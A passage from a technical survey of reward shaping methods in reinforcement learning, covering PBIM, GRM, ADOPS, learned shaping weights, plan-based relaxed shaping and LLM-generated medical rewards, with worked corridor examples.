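Another approach lets the agent collect the extra reward as usual and subtracts it later. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) develops this approach for intrinsic motivation, which rewards behavior such as exploring, independently of the task. These rewards usually depend on everything the agent has seen so far, not just on a single step. The count-based bonus in ProgressCounts is an example.

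In their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), the agent receives each bonus when it earns it. On the last step of the episode, it receives

−U / γᴺ⁻¹,

where U is the discounted sum of all the earlier bonuses and N is the number of steps. After discounting, the last step removes exactly U. In the corridor with the bonus of 0.5, an agent that walks to the goal earns 0.5 on the first step and pays back 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 on the second. Its return is 0.5 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.9, the same as without the bonus. An agent that shuttles until time runs out keeps nothing.

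The method preserves the optimal policies if no bonus depends on actions the agent takes after earning it. At any point in the episode, each future bonus is cancelled by its own deduction, leaving only the deductions for earlier bonuses, which the next action can't change. A reward program that uses only the current step meets this condition. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) note in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that most rewards for "empowerment", the influence of an agent's actions on future states, do not.

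That second paper also generalizes the method, under the name generalized reward matching (GRM), so that repayment can happen earlier. The agent must repay every bonus exactly once in total and never before receiving it. One version repays each bonus after a delay of D steps, with interest to make up for discounting. With D = 1, the reward for step t is

Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁ / γ,

where Fₜ is the bonus for that step. This is ordinary potential-based shaping with the previous bonus, divided by γ, as the potential. A one-step delay therefore amounts to using the generated score as Φ.

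According to their abstracts, the 2024 papers tested these methods on a key-and-door grid and a cliff-walking task. The methods kept agents from settling on suboptimal policies and in some cases sped up training.

Long episodes are harder to handle because, at γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus from the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires a final deduction about 23,000 times as large. Positive bonuses followed by a large final deduction can also teach the agent to delay the end of the episode. One version of PBIM reduces this effect by subtracting the average bonus from each step.

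### Correcting the bonus only where it misleads

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, argue that repaying everything is more than invariance requires. An agent can keep a bonus as long as the bonus doesn't change which actions are best. Their method, ADOPS, needs two separate value estimates for the current policy, one for the base reward (V_E for the state and Q_E for the action) and one for the bonuses (V_I). For each step it computes

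Ω = V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F,

where F is the bonus for the step. Ω is the amount by which the action's total value, bonuses included, falls short of the state's total value. If the base reward alone makes the action worse than the current policy (Q_E < V_E) but Ω is zero or negative, the bonus is making a bad action look good. ADOPS then adds Ω minus a tiny constant, which pushes the action just below the policy again. If the action is at least as good as the policy but Ω is positive, ADOPS adds Ω to bring it level.

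Suppose the agent in the corridor currently walks to the goal, with the bonus of 0.5 for entering s1. Turning back from s1 has a base value of 0.81 instead of 1, but would let the agent collect the bonus again. Ω is therefore 1 − 0.81 + 0 − 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = −0.26, so ADOPS penalizes turning back by slightly more than 0.26. Entering s1 on the way to the goal needs no correction, so the agent keeps the full 0.5.

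The method does not require episodes to end, and bonuses may depend on future actions. However, the proof needs accurate values and an assumption about the learning algorithm. The corridor shows why the assumption is needed. If the agent is already shuttling, its total value in s1 is 2.37, all from bonuses. ADOPS raises the value of going to the goal to 2.37 as well, so the two options are tied. Once the agent adopts the policy of going to the goal, shuttling has a strictly lower value. Forbes and colleagues assume that a converged algorithm won't stay with a policy like shuttling if changing one action is never worse and becomes strictly better once adopted.

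The comparison used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent rarely finds any reward without an exploration bonus. The bonus was random network distillation, which rewards the agent for reaching screens where a predictor network's error is still high. Earlier work found that this bonus makes agents seek out danger in the game.

| Method | Runs | Game reward, compared with the uncorrected bonus |
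|---|---|---|
| Repay everything at the end (PBIM) | 1 per version | Never earned any |
| Repay after one step (GRM) | 10 | Lower (p = 0.031) |
| Repay after one step, average bonus subtracted | 10 | Lower (p = 0.009) |
| Fade the bonus out by mid-training (adapted from PIES) | 20 | Lower, borderline (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher on average |
| ADOPS, with the correction phased in | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |

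The agents with the fading bonus did well at first, then got worse as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. In this game the agent apparently needs the bonus throughout training as its main source of guidance. Phasing in the ADOPS correction helped, probably because value estimates are poor early in training.

The evidence that the corrected bonus outperforms the uncorrected one comes from one game and one borderline result. Forbes and colleagues also tested only one fading schedule and used single runs to choose how long to wait before cancelling each bonus. A reward program written by a language model might be easier to correct than an exploration bonus because it doesn't change during training, but these experiments did not include one.

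### Giving up exact invariance

Other methods can change the optimal policy but limit the damage. Bahrpeyma lists Hu et al. (2020) among methods that adjust shaping or replacement rewards according to measured task performance. When the shaping weights w are learned, an inner loop trains a policy on the base reward plus w times the shaping reward, and an outer loop adjusts w to increase the policy's return under the base reward.

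With the bonus of 0.5 in the corridor, finishing is the best policy only if w is below 0.42, the same threshold as for ξ in PIES. At w = 1 the trained agent shuttles and its base return is 0, so the outer loop can improve that return by lowering w. Since w = 0 is always an option, the best weight does at least as well on the base reward as no shaping. But the outer loop has to find that weight, which is difficult when the base reward is so sparse that every weight yields zero return early in training.

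*Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint, 2021) preserves where the agent ends up, but not necessarily how it gets there. It defines the optimal final volume as the smallest set of states in which an optimal agent is certain to be from some point onwards. For a pushing task, this might be all states with the box at its target. A new reward preserves the final volume if its optimal policies end up inside that set, even if they take a longer or more wasteful route.

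Their theorem covers tasks that pay 1 on every step the agent spends in the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The new reward must also pay 1 in the goal region, and it may pay anything up to Δ, a number below 1, in other states. If an optimal agent needs t₀ steps to reach the goal for good, the final volume is safe when

γ > Δ^(1/(t₀ − 1)).

The repeated reward at the goal is essential. If the corridor's goal gave a reward of 1 on every step forever, entering it from s1 would be worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, while waiting in s1 for a reward of 0.5 per step would be worth only 5. If the goal gave its reward once and ended the episode, waiting would be worth more than entering.

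This freedom lets the designer use a plan directly as a reward. In the experiments, a simulated robot pushed a box across a table, and 10% of its movements were random. Schubert and colleagues wrote the plan by hand for a world without noise. Outside the goal region, the reward rose towards 0.5 as the robot got closer to the planned path and further along it. They also trained agents using the same function, multiplied by 50, as a potential.

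Some of the 40 agents that received the plan as a direct reward succeeded consistently after about 300 episodes. No agent with the potential or without shaping did so within 1,500 episodes. In an easier pushing task, one of the 40 agents with the potential succeeded, while most of those with the direct reward did. The direct reward also had an advantage when the agents learned with PPO.

One possible reason is that potential-based shaping can cancel the reward for partial progress. In a toy example, an agent reaches a flag, fails to grab it and moves on. If the potential is 0.5 at the flag and 0 elsewhere, and γ = 0.7, arriving gives a shaping reward of 0.35 and leaving gives −0.5, which is discounted to −0.35. The return from the start is therefore 0, the same as if the agent had never been near the flag. A plain reward of 0.5 for reaching the flag would remain in the return and indicate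 that the agent had moved in the right direction. FLORA addresses this problem within potential-based shaping by storing the highest level reached.

The comparison may still be unfair to potentials, because the factor of 50 looks too large. With γ = 0.9, no state in the pushing task can be worth more than 10, but the potential reached 25 at the end of the plan. On every step that a robot stayed there, it received 1 for being at the goal and lost 2.5 through shaping. Schubert and colleagues tried several shapes for the function but kept the factor at 50. Under Müller and Kudenko's limits, a much smaller factor would have been a better test.

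The guarantee for the direct reward is also weaker than it seems. With Δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, it covers only goals at most seven steps away. The robot moved at most 0.1 units per step, so it could travel at most 0.7 units in seven steps, on a table three units wide. This distance limit disappears if the agent can raise its reward at every step, which depends on how closely the robot can follow the plan despite the noise. A plan that is wrong as a whole, such as one that leads to a dead end, could mislead the agent entirely.

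### When the added reward should change behaviour

Invariance is most useful when the designer trusts the base reward. If a test can check whether the peg is in the hole, the designer can let a language model write the potential without worrying that mistakes in it will change the optimal policy. Invariance is less useful when the base reward is wrong, as with the BIRD reference rewards that rewarded thrashing more than walking. The designer may then want the generated reward to change the optimal policy.

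In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write rewards for treating patients in intensive care. They point out that strict invariance makes sense only if the base reward already defines ideal behaviour. Survival, the natural base reward, doesn't, because an agent could pursue it with needlessly aggressive treatment.

The language model in MedR first picks the measurements that matter for a disease, and clinicians check its choice. It then writes code for a potential that is high when these measurements are close to healthy values. Old measurements count for less, since a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago says little about the patient now. The reward for each step is

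γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a),

where C(a) is the cost of the treatment and λ is its weight. Keeping the cost outside the potential means that it doesn't cancel, which is what the energy penalty needed.

However, this formula contains no separate reward for survival, so the agent's whole incentive to make patients better comes from the final potential. Over T steps, the potentials telescope to γᵀΦ(x_T, T) − Φ(x₀, 0). If the designer set the final potential to zero, as policy invariance requires, only the costs would depend on the agent's choices, and the best policy would be the lowest-cost treatment, usually none. The potential form therefore provides no invariance here. It does ensure that the agent's choices affect the total reward only through the patient's final condition and the treatment costs, so the agent can't gain reward by making a patient worse and then better.

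Nobody can test candidate rewards on patients, so MedR selects among them using hospital records. It ranks a reward higher if its total is higher for patients who survived with stable organ function, lower when measurements were old, and higher when small doses brought large improvements. Xu and colleagues report that the resulting policies scored 77% above the clinicians' treatment for sepsis, 67% for ventilation and 60% for dialysis. These scores are estimates from recorded treatments and can be unreliable for policies that differ much from what the clinicians did.

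FLORA and the Progress Reward Model also use a language model to write potentials, but they add a reward for completing the task. This is better when a completion test exists, and a designer can extend it to include penalties. Terms that measure progress go into the potential, where errors affect only learning speed. Terms that should change behaviour, such as penalties on contact force or drug doses, go into the base reward, where a person can review them. Reviewing two or three terms in the base reward is easier than checking every line of a generated program for exploits.

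The designer still has to choose the weights in the base reward. For the scratching arm, one weight sets the penalty on force relative to the reward for relieving an itch. If that weight is too low, the optimal policy will press too hard, and potential-based shaping won't correct this because it preserves the optimal policy.
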